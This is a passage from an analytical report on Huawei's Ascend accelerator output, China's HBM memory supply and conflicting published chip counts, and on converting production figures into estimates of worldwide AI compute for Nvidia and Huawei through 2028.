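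Leaving out the 950PRs affects an estimate of computing power somewhat less than a count of chips. They make up 50% of the units in Epoch AI's figures, but about 43% of the arithmetic speed and about 31% of the memory speed. Counting only HBM therefore causes a smaller error in estimates of decode capacity, which depends mostly on memory speed, than in estimates of how much arithmetic China can do.

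The 750,000 is also the number Huawei reportedly plans to ship, whereas Epoch AI derived the other numbers in the table from a supply of parts. The supply of logic dies would allow far more. At 48 good dies per wafer and an 80% packaging yield, 750,000 950PRs need about 39,000 wafers, or around 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) repeated the target in November, citing an unnamed broker's report. It added that the 950PR was in mass production and that ByteDance and Alibaba were moving ahead with test orders. The broker may have taken the target from earlier news reports, so this is weak confirmation.

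Huawei is also designing a custom HBM that doesn't follow industry standards. It will present the design in February 2027, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026), with a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as HBM4's. The design bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them into stacks. Makers of ordinary HBM can test dies first and stack only the good ones, but bonding whole wafers joins good dies to bad ones. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked and the defects fell at random, only 33% of the stacks (0.8⁵) would have five good layers. The usual formula for converting wafers to stacks would therefore give far too many stacks, unless the design could tolerate some bad layers.

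### Other designers

The supply of parts gives a total for all of China, which analysts then have to divide between Huawei and its competitors. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba make more of their own accelerators. If CXMT makes 1.4 million stacks in 2026, these competitors would get about 350,000, enough for 70,000 accelerators with four stacks each or 35,000 with eight. They would also have received 20% of the foreign stockpile, or 2.6 million stacks, far more than they would get from CXMT in 2026.

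Cambricon competes with Huawei for logic dies as well, since SMIC makes them for both. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's new factories to free some of SMIC's capacity for Cambricon. The extra capacity would help Cambricon only if it also had enough HBM, and each stack it bought from CXMT would leave one fewer for other buyers. An analyst who adds up separate forecasts for each Chinese designer should therefore check that the total does not require more HBM than is available.

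Several companies seem to be short of parts. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised their accelerator prices by 20 to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs made it harder to increase production. Cambricon's latest sales also missed expectations as chip supply tightened, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). Any production estimate based on Cambricon's revenue would have to allow for the higher prices.

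### CXMT's HBM in late 2026

CXMT's progress has been slower than the higher forecasts assumed. In February, Grunewald and Akula described the company as making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first produced in 2016. They also said it planned to skip a generation. CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, though these may have been mostly samples.

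By late October it had sent samples to several Chinese designers, but limited production was up to two months away, according to Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. That should still be enough for the 950DT, which Epoch AI says needs memory of at least HBM3 class. In late November no Chinese maker had HBM in volume, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*.

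The most recent report, 장 (2026), *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, is more optimistic. It describes a December analysis according to which CXMT has begun mass-producing HBM3E with a 40% yield. This doesn't necessarily contradict Reuters. CXMT had given customers both a standard version and one modified to improve the yield, so the two figures could be for different versions as well as different months. They could also measure different things, such as single dies and finished stacks.

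Either way, the improvement came too late to add much to the 2026 supply. Memory from wafers that CXMT started in the autumn will mostly reach accelerators in 2027. That makes 7 million Chinese stacks in 2026 very unlikely, and even 2 million looks high if we count only stacks good enough for the 950DT.

Epoch AI's figure of 320,000 950DTs is probably too high as well. According to 中财网, the broker expected volume supply only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, limited mainly by production capacity rather than demand. If no 950DTs were finished in 2026, Epoch AI's total would fall from 1.5 million to 1.18 million. The true total is probably closer to 1.18 million, if Huawei meets its target for the 950PR.

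CXMT's yield will matter much more in 2027. If its HBM capacity climbs steadily to 55,000 wafers a month, about 385,000 wafers will be made early enough to go into that year's accelerators. The table again assumes 50 possible stacks per wafer and an 80% packaging yield, with Huawei getting 70% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, has 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the smaller 950DT.

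| CXMT's combined yield | CXMT stacks, 2027 | If Huawei made only 96 GB 950DTs | If Huawei made only 960DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 million | 610,000 | 200,000 |
| 30% | 5.8 million | 920,000 | 310,000 |
| 40% | 7.7 million | 1.2 million | 410,000 |

Doubling the yield doubles the number of accelerators, but switching from the 950DT to the 960DT cuts it by two-thirds. Total computing power falls by less, because each 960DT is about twice as fast. CXMT may convert its lines more slowly than SemiAnalysis expects, because ordinary DRAM has become so profitable.

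Huawei doesn't seem to be counting on CXMT for all of this memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Downing also found that Huawei was already shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. A count that starts from CXMT's wafers would miss accelerators with memory from customers or unnamed suppliers, and Huawei's own purchases would not include memory that customers bought.

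## Why do published counts of Huawei's chips differ so much?

Published figures for Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips to more than 800,000, and forecasts for 2026 range from 250,000 to over 5 million. Most of the spread comes from differences in definition. Some figures are for dies and others for finished accelerators, and some are for what Huawei could make rather than what it sold. Most of the large gaps close when the definitions match. Analysts still disagree about how many 910Cs Huawei made in 2025 and how many of its dies came from SMIC.

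### The 2025 figures

The lowest figure came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. A week earlier, TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver over 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs that year.

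Bloomberg's September 2025 figures came from people familiar with Huawei's plans (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). The market-research firm IDC made its count after the year had ended, and Reuters reviewed IDC's data (Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*, 2026).

| Published | Source | Figure | Unit | What it measures |
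|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kessler | at or below 200,000 | Ascends | production capacity |
| By June 2025 | Wall Street Journal, via TrendForce | over 800,000 | 910Bs and 910Cs | planned deliveries |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | all Ascends | forecast output, limited by HBM |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | about 300,000 | 910Cs | planned sales and Huawei's own use |
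| September 2025 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | up to 1 million | dies | planned output, including stock |
| December 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans, via McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | chips, probably 910Cs | planned production |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | all Ascends | estimated production |
| April 2026 | IDC, via Khaleej Times | 812,000 | AI chips | shipments |

Bloomberg's two figures and the Wall Street Journal's are nearly compatible, although they look far apart. A 910C has two dies, so 300,000 of them use 600,000 of the million dies. If Huawei put the other 400,000 into 910Bs, which have one die each, it would have about 700,000 accelerators in all, 14% below IDC's count.

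The estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 also makes sense if it covers only 910Cs. But then it should be compared with the 653,000 910Cs in Patel and colleagues' total, which is still around twice as many. Epoch AI's figure of 610,000 910Cs, for 2025 and the end of 2024, is close to Patel and colleagues' count.

IDC's total can't settle this because the published figures don't split Huawei's shipments by model. The table shows what each view would mean if the total were 812,000. The last column assumes a packaging yield of 80%.

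| 910Cs in 2025 | 910Bs | Dies in finished chips | HBM stacks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (Bloomberg) | 512,000 | 1.1 million | 5.6 million |
| 653,000 (Patel and colleagues) | 159,000 | 1.5 million | 7.3 million |

The second mix has about a third more computing power than the first, since both models use the same dies. It also uses 1.8 million more stacks of Huawei's foreign memory, enough to finish about 180,000 910Cs. If Bloomberg's sources were right about 2025, Huawei would have had that much more memory left for 2026.

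### The Commerce Department's 200,000

Kessler's figure was for capacity, which is normally higher than output, so the gap with 812,000 is harder to explain. One possible explanation is that he counted only accelerators with logic dies made in China. Huawei had received more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and the research firm TechInsights found in October 2025 that the 910C's critical parts came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, according to the House Select Committee on China (2025). McGuire thought SMIC might have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs.

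Kessler didn't say that he was excluding TSMC's dies, though, and excluding them doesn't remove the disagreement. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though they expected many of those dies to go unused for lack of HBM. They called the reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Bloomberg's figure of up to a million dies doesn't help decide between the two estimates, because it includes dies that Huawei already had in stock.

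Huawei's revenue is a rough check on how many chips it sold. The company made $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If it had sold 200,000 chips, the average price would have been $37,500, about what Nvidia charges for the far more powerful B200. If it had sold 812,000, the average would have been about $9,200. The revenue may include servers and networking equipment, which would lower the true chip price, and it may leave out chips Huawei kept for its own cloud. Neither adjustment makes 200,000 a plausible number of Ascend chips sold.

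### How good were the 2025 forecasts?

Kessler's upper limit was 75% below IDC's figure of 812,000, while the figures from The Wall Street Journal and from Patel and colleagues were within about 1% of it. The newspaper's accuracy is more impressive because it published in the first half of the year, whereas Patel and colleagues published in September. Epoch AI made its estimate of 800,000 afterwards, so it wasn't a forecast.

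A match within 1% is partly luck, because IDC seems to count more kinds of chip than the forecasters did. IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, which would be nearly half of the 4.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold worldwide. US rules blocked much of Nvidia's Chinese business that year, so IDC probably included smaller Nvidia cards that Epoch AI leaves out.

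Cambricon's numbers suggest the same thing. IDC's count of about 116,000 cards shipped is almost the same as the 117,436 units in Cambricon's annual report, which include its small chips. The close match is evidence that IDC's count is accurate, but if IDC counted Huawei's products just as broadly, some of the 812,000 may be less powerful than a 910B. The number of 910Bs and 910Cs could then be somewhat lower, though only a very large number of small chips would reduce it to 400,000.

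### Numbers that changed in quotation

"1.6 million" appears in two unrelated calculations from September 2025. Patel and colleagues divided 13 million stacks of foreign HBM by eight and got enough memory for 1.6 million 910Cs. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to distribute up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, made up as follows:

- 600,000 910Cs with two dies each, or 1.2 million dies
- 100,000 units of a new chip with four dies each, or 400,000 dies

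Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million dies is a plan for one year and corresponds to 700,000 accelerators. Patel and colleagues' figure is 1.6 million accelerators, which would contain 3.2 million dies, and it is the most that a stockpile could support over several years.

*The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) merges the die and HBM figures, stating that Huawei's ceiling of 1.6 million dies is "derived from approximately 13 million HBM stacks". A reader who mistook those dies for accelerators would overestimate the 2026 plan reported by Bloomberg by a factor of 2.3. SemiWiki correctly counted dies but changed Bloomberg's "up to 1 million" for 2025 to "about 1 million", which makes an upper limit look like an estimate.

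A more consequential mistake seems to involve the year. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to complete only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips in 2025 because of the HBM shortage. In SemiAnalysis's report, Patel and colleagues gave 805,000 for 2025. Their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 910Cs made with Chinese HBM in 2026. McGuire probably attached the 2026 figure to 2025, but the lower ends of the two ranges don't match, so the source may be another SemiAnalysis estimate.

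McGuire also attributed to SemiAnalysis an estimate that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025. But Patel and colleagues' figures for SMIC add up to almost 1.5 million accelerators, which would need nearly 2.5 million dies. Patel and colleagues do seem to have meant accelerators rather than dies, because they estimated that Huawei could have finished 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 with enough HBM. At a packaging yield of 80%, that would take about 1.47 million sets of dies.

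These changes made Huawei's output look smaller than the published estimates implied. McGuire's central case for 2025 was 400,000 910Cs. McGuire described 800,000 as "double the highest public estimates", but the Wall Street Journal and SemiAnalysis had already published figures of that size. However, McGuire also ran the comparison with Nvidia using 800,000 910Cs, so the main result did not depend on the lower number.

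The Commerce Department's figure also changed as it was repeated. Kessler gave it as an upper limit on Huawei's capacity. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) said that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000" Ascends. In McGuire's version, the department had said that China would make 200,000 AI chips.

Another version was circulating before Kessler spoke. TrendForce relayed a Bloomberg report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put China's output of advanced chips at about 200,000, including smartphone chips. The total can't include smartphone chips, because SMIC makes Huawei's advanced phone processors and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones. Lutnick most likely meant AI chips, and someone lost the distinction along the way.

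IDC's count has since appeared under other names. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gave the same shipment figures for Nvidia, Huawei, AMD and their main rivals. It credited them to the Chinese website Guancha.cn in the text and to TrendForce in the table. An analyst collecting estimates could easily mistake IDC, Guancha.cn and TrendForce for three independent sources of the 812,000 figure.

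### The 2026 figures

The estimates for 2026 differ even more, partly because they cover different chips. When White House officials approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, they considered estimates that 910C capacity would rise to "a few million" in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by the House Select Committee on China. In March, RTHK (2026) reported that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 950PRs, the version of its new chip that has no HBM.

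| Published | Source | Figure | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs | output using only Chinese HBM |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | over 5 million | 910Cs | output if all advanced logic had HBM |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | 600,000 | 910Cs | planned production |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | up to 1.6 million | dies | planned output, including stock |
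| December 2025 | US officials, via the House Select Committee on China | "a few million" | 910Cs | production capacity |
| December 2025 | McGuire | 1 million (high case 2 million) | 910Cs and 950s | assumed production |
| March 2026 | RTHK | 750,000 | 950PRs | planned shipments |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal, via Epoch AI | 1.5 million | all Ascends | expected shipments |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | all Ascends | estimated production |

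The officials' "few million" is the same order of magnitude as Patel and colleagues' figure of over 5 million. If the officials' figure also came from logic capacity, it included many 910Cs for which Huawei had no memory.

Epoch AI's estimate can be taken apart by source of memory, which makes it possible to compare it with the lower figures.

| What the count includes | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|
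| All memory | 1.5 million |
| HBM only, so no 950PRs | 750,000 |
| HBM only, without smuggling | 520,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM only | 240,000 |

The last row is close to Patel and colleagues' 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators, so a sixfold gap between the two organizations nearly disappears. The accelerator counts alone would be weak evidence of agreement, because Epoch AI counts 950DTs, which have four memory stacks each, while Patel and colleagues count 910Cs, which have eight. But the memory forecasts are also similar. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.5 million Chinese stacks of 24 GB, or 37 million GB. Patel and colleagues' 2 million stacks would hold 32 million GB if each had 16 GB, as in the 910C.

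Bloomberg's 700,000 accelerators are close to the 750,000 in the second row, but the mix is again different. Epoch AI expects 430,000 910Cs, while Bloomberg's sources expected 600,000. The new chip in Bloomberg's report, planned for late 2026, may be the 950DT, which was due at the same time. Epoch AI describes the 950 as having two logic dies, but an image said to show the 950PR also has what look like separate dies for input and output. Bloomberg's sources may have included those in their count of four dies. If so, even two die counts can't be compared without checking which dies each includes.

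Epoch AI and the Wall Street Journal both give a figure of 1.5 million, but their agreement is less useful as a check. The newspaper reported what Huawei expected to ship, and half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's reported target for the 950PR, so both figures could be too high if Huawei's projections were too optimistic.

### What is known about 2026 so far

Nobody has yet published a count of Huawei's 2026 shipments, but they can be roughly estimated from its expected revenue. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, based on orders it had already received. At the 2025 average price of $9,200 per chip, that would be 1.3 million chips. The price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%, and if average prices rose as much, the same revenue would mean 1.1 million. Both figures are uncertain because the mix of chips has changed since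 2025 and some of the orders may not be delivered in 2026.

TrendForce's forecast points to a higher total. The firm expects Chinese companies' shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in August. If Huawei's shipments grew at that rate from IDC's 812,000, they would reach about 1.5 million. But the forecast covers all Chinese designers, and some of Huawei's competitors may be growing faster.

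Huawei's statements suggest that supply, rather than demand, limits its chip production. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said in the autumn that it lacked the capacity to meet demand even within China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei also raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data center, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

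Xu also said that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, but this is little help in estimating Huawei's volume because Nvidia sells few chips there. Nvidia said that H200s for China brought in less than 1% of its data-center revenue in the July quarter, which is under $890 million, or at most about 35,000 chips at $25,600 each.

Together with CXMT's delays, this evidence makes a total of 1.1 to 1.3 million more likely than 1.5 million. If the total is under 1.25 million, McGuire's central assumption of 1 million will be closer than the Wall Street Journal's figure, whereas the Journal's was closer in 2025. Either way, the 910C capacity of "a few million" is far too high to use as an estimate of output.

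The 950PR is the least certain part of the total. RTHK reported that mass production would begin in April and full-scale shipments in the second half of the year, while Epoch AI puts the start of mass production in the first quarter. JPMorgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, so only wafers started by the end of April could become accelerators in 2026. If "mass production" in April meant starting wafers, Huawei would have almost no 950PRs to ship before December. More likely, Huawei had started many of the wafers in 2025, and the April date refers to a later step.

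If Huawei made only half of its 750,000 950PRs in time and no 950DTs, its 2026 output would be about 805,000 accelerators, almost the same as in 2025. It would then need an average price about 60% higher than in 2025 to reach $12 billion.

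## How do production counts feed estimates and forecasts of compute?

A year's production is a flow of new chips, while the computing power that AI developers can use is a stock that builds up over several years. To get from one to the other, an analyst converts the chips to H100e, adds up the years, and leaves out chips that have failed or that nobody has installed yet:

working compute = sum over past quarters of (chips sold × H100e per chip × share still working)

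The sum stops a quarter or two before the present, because the newest chips are still on their way into data centers.

### From chips sold to chips running

Chip counts can't be added directly to get total compute because chips differ in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2023 Google received 388,000 of its small TPU v5e chips and Nvidia sold 422,000 H100s and H200s. The TPUs added only 77,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of compute, less than a fifth as much as Nvidia's chips.

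The table adds up Epoch AI's early estimates, which cover only Nvidia and Google because its data on other designers start in 2024.

| Period | Compute sold (H100e) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 283,000 | 283,000 |
| Q1 2023 | 117,000 | 400,000 |
| Q2 2023 | 245,000 | 645,000 |
| Q3 2023 | 394,000 | 1.04 million |
| Q4 2023 | 534,000 | 1.57 million |

If installation took one quarter, only the chips sold by September were running at the end of 2023, so working compute was 1.04 million H100e, a third less than the total sold.

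The delay between a chip's sale and its use is uncertain. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nvidia may also record a sale before the cloud company receives anything, for example when Nvidia sells to a server manufacturer. Of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, around 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and around 12 million if it was two.

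Retirements matter less. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, because most of the stock is too new to have worn out. Scrapping all 1.57 million H100e in the table would remove only 8% of the total sold by the end of 2025. Failures among newer chips could matter a little more. If a tenth of working chips failed each year while sales grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would be about 10% smaller than the sum of past sales. The loss would be larger if sales stopped growing, since the average chip would be older.

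### The world total and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. By May the figure was 20 million. Most of that increase probably came from adding one more quarter of sales, since the total sold by September 2025 was already about 16 million. *Largest AI Data Center* gives 20.2 million H100e in operation at the end of March 2026, which fits the same sales total if chips begin operating about a quarter after they are sold.

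Growth rates for the stock of compute (total capacity) and the flow (compute sold each quarter) are easy to confuse. The stock tripled during 2025. The flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In 2023 it grew about sixfold. After a jump like that, the stock grows faster than the flow for a while, because older chips make up little of the total, and then its growth slows towards the flow's rate. This slowdown seems to be happening, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed 2.6-fold growth in total capacity over a year in November 2026.

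These rates give a rough total for the end of 2026. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, about 13 million were sold that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, another 33 million would be sold, bringing the total sold to about 53 million, of which perhaps 42 million would be running at the end of the year. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin. If sales merely doubled in 2026, the total sold would be about 47 million.

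Spending provides a check on the growth rate of compute sales. According to *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, spending must grow about 68% a year for compute sales to grow 2.5-fold a year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year.

News reports sometimes mistake H100e for a count of physical chips. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* relays a report that credits Epoch AI with a count of 20 million AI chips in the world's data centers and expects 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's 20 million is in H100e. The average Nvidia accelerator of 2026 already counts as about four H100e, so a stock of 200 million H100e in 2028 would contain far fewer than 200 million chips.

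The world total is also a poor guide to how much compute any one developer can use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100e, a quarter of what was running if the delay was three months. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's part, about 1.7 million, from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-center power that the company disclosed, so that estimate doesn't depend on chip sales. A developer with a small share can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of new production, but only for a time. If OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. The supply of packaging and memory would limit how fast they could grow long before then.

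### Nvidia and Huawei in 2026

Epoch AI's 2026 estimates are 23 million H100e for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei, or 3.9 H100e per Nvidia chip and about 0.6 per Huawei chip. The table shows how the mix of accelerators and memory sources described earlier leads to Huawei's total.

| Accelerator | Number | H100e each | Total H100e | Memory bandwidth each | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
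| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 | 1.6 TB/s | 1.2 million TB/s |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 | 3.2 TB/s | 1.4 million TB/s |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.5 | 160,000 | 4.0 TB/s | 1.3 million TB/s |
| All | 1.5 million | | 880,000 | | 3.9 million TB/s |

Memory speed, or bandwidth, is often the better measure for running large language models. Epoch AI doesn't publish a total for Nvidia's bandwidth in 2026, but puts it at 71 times that of the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM, which implies about 68 million TB/s.

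| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| Arithmetic | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e | 3.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.9 million TB/s | 68 million TB/s | 5.7% |

Huawei's position is therefore about 50% better when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic performance, though it's still far behind. Neither measure includes software or the links between chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software makes its real performance worse than the H100e figure suggests. Huawei partly compensates by connecting many more chips in one system. It plans a system with up to 8,192 chips for late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well such a system works.

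The choice of measure can also change growth rates. Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold over the same year.

The 23 million figure for Nvidia depends heavily on how many of its chips are Rubins. The bandwidth total implies an average of about 11.6 TB/s per chip. A B300 has 8 TB/s and a Rubin has 22 TB/s, so if Nvidia made only those two, about a quarter were Rubins. That share looks high, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July and expected Rubin to bring in only about a fifth of data-center revenue in the following quarter.

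A Rubin has 2.6 times the peak 4-bit arithmetic speed of a B300. If Rubins make up an eighth of Nvidia's 2026 chips, Nvidia's total would be closer to 20 million H100e, with the same number of chips. Huawei's total is probably too high as well. Without the 950DTs, which may not arrive in volume until 2027, it would be 720,000 H100e, or 3.6% of 20 million. The two corrections nearly cancel, so Epoch AI's ratio barely changes.

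### The forecast to 2028

For later years, Epoch AI derives both companies' output from SemiAnalysis's estimates of HBM wafers. It converts the wafers to chips as described earlier for CXMT, then multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each. In the main forecast, Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM, with none from stockpiles or smuggling, and no slower memory.

The gap between the companies then splits into two factors:

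gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte

| Nvidia's output as a multiple of Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total compute | about 200 | about 100 |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

In this forecast, Huawei's memory shortage eases quickly, but Nvidia gets more computation out of each gigabyte of memory, which offsets most of Huawei's gain relative to Nvidia. By 2028, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) a year, and Nvidia would make nearly 100 million.

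Epoch AI also estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, it would have roughly as much usable HBM as Nvidia, but its output would rise only to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. At the $15 per gigabyte Epoch AI assumes, the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion. At the $31 per gigabyte TrendForce forecasts for 2027, it would cost more than $80 billion.

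Huawei could get more compute from its HBM by pairing each gigabyte with more logic, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC, and logic could replace HBM as the limit.

In a rougher calculation for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China's HBM wafer capacity grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's estimated output in 2028. This is only a scenario, because it uses a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't announced.

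### Nvidia's share of the memory

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 69% of the world's HBM in 2025, and assumes that this share falls to 52% in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028. This is a steep fall given that Nvidia's sales are still growing fast.

The 69% is a share of value and the later figures are shares of output, but that can explain at most a small part of the difference. A company with 52% of the gigabytes would account for 69% of the spending only if it paid about twice as much per gigabyte as everyone else. But Cantor heard that Nvidia pays less than Broadcom and AMD for the same generation of memory.

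The fall must therefore come mostly from faster growth at other companies, and some evidence supports this. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. They averaged 2.5 H100e each, so most were probably seventh-generation chips or newer. At 192 GB each, they would contain about 154 million GB of HBM. The world supply of 3.4 billion GB calculated earlier for 2026 averages 850 million GB a quarter, which puts Google's share at 18%, compared with 8% of the market by value in 2025. A lower share for Nvidia is plausible, although 44% is still a guess about contracts that the memory makers keep secret.

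The assumption makes Nvidia's lead look smaller. If Nvidia kept 69% of HBM and could get enough logic and packaging to match, it would produce about 30 million H100e in 2026 and over 150 million in 2028.

The memory in each Rubin Ultra chip is a second uncertainty, and it matters because Rubin Ultra makes up most of Nvidia's output in the 2028 forecast. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB per chip. The table varies only this figure and keeps Nvidia's memory supply and the chip's speed fixed.

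| Memory per Rubin Ultra | Nvidia's 2028 output | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|
| 192 GB | 133 million H100e | 0.8% |
| 256 GB | 100 million H100e | 1.0% |
| 384 GB | 67 million H100e | 1.5% |

With the 1,024 GB of memory that analysts first expected, Nvidia's output would fall to about 25 million H100e, or 46 million if the larger version were also twice as fast as Rubin. Huawei would remain far behind in every case. But when the forecast is used to estimate the world's total compute rather than the gap between the two companies, 100 million is one point in a range that spans at least a factor of two.

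### How earlier forecasts turned out

Analysts used packaging and memory supply to forecast compute before the latest shortages. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI identified advanced packaging and HBM as the main limits on accelerator production and expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Their central estimate was that 100 million H100e (range 20 million to 400 million) could be available for a single training run by 2030.

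Supplies of both parts then grew at or above the top of that range. The year-end capacities given earlier imply that TSMC packaged about 310,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and more than twice as many, 645,000, in 2025. The HBM market grew by 91% in dollars. Nvidia's unit sales grew much more slowly, from about 3.8 million in 2024 to 4.5 million in 2025. The unsold H20s and H200s explain part of the difference, and Blackwell's larger packages explain much of the rest. The compute sold in 2025 grew 2.7-fold, but a forecaster who assumed that chip numbers would grow as fast as wafers would have overestimated unit sales.

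The estimate of 100 million H100e still looks reasonable. If annual compute sales grew by only 50% a year after 2026, far more slowly than now, the world total would pass 450 million H100e by the end of 2030. A training run with 100 million would need a little over a fifth of that. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would be around 2 billion, but spending on AI would have to increase roughly eightfold from a level already close to $1 trillion a year.

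The *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) published with AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the world's AI compute will grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. This combines 65% annual growth in chip production, based partly on the expansion of packaging and HBM, with 35% annual growth in the performance of each chip.

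| End of year | AI 2027's path | Sold, from Epoch AI's figures | Running after one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million |
| 2026 | 41 million | about 53 million | about 42 million |

AI 2027's forecast of total compute has been accurate so far, if it meant compute in operation, but its assumptions about the sources of growth have been less accurate. Nvidia's unit sales are growing by about 31% in 2026, about half the rate AI 2027 expected for total chip production, so faster chips have made up much of the difference. Counting Blackwell's dies instead of its packages would bring production growth closer to the forecast for the years when Nvidia moved to two-die chips.

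### Two estimates of China's compute

In 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's total compute in two ways. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips China could have obtained, while Nick Corvino estimated how many chips its AI services would need. They compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

Zakaria's count, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, has four parts.

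| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
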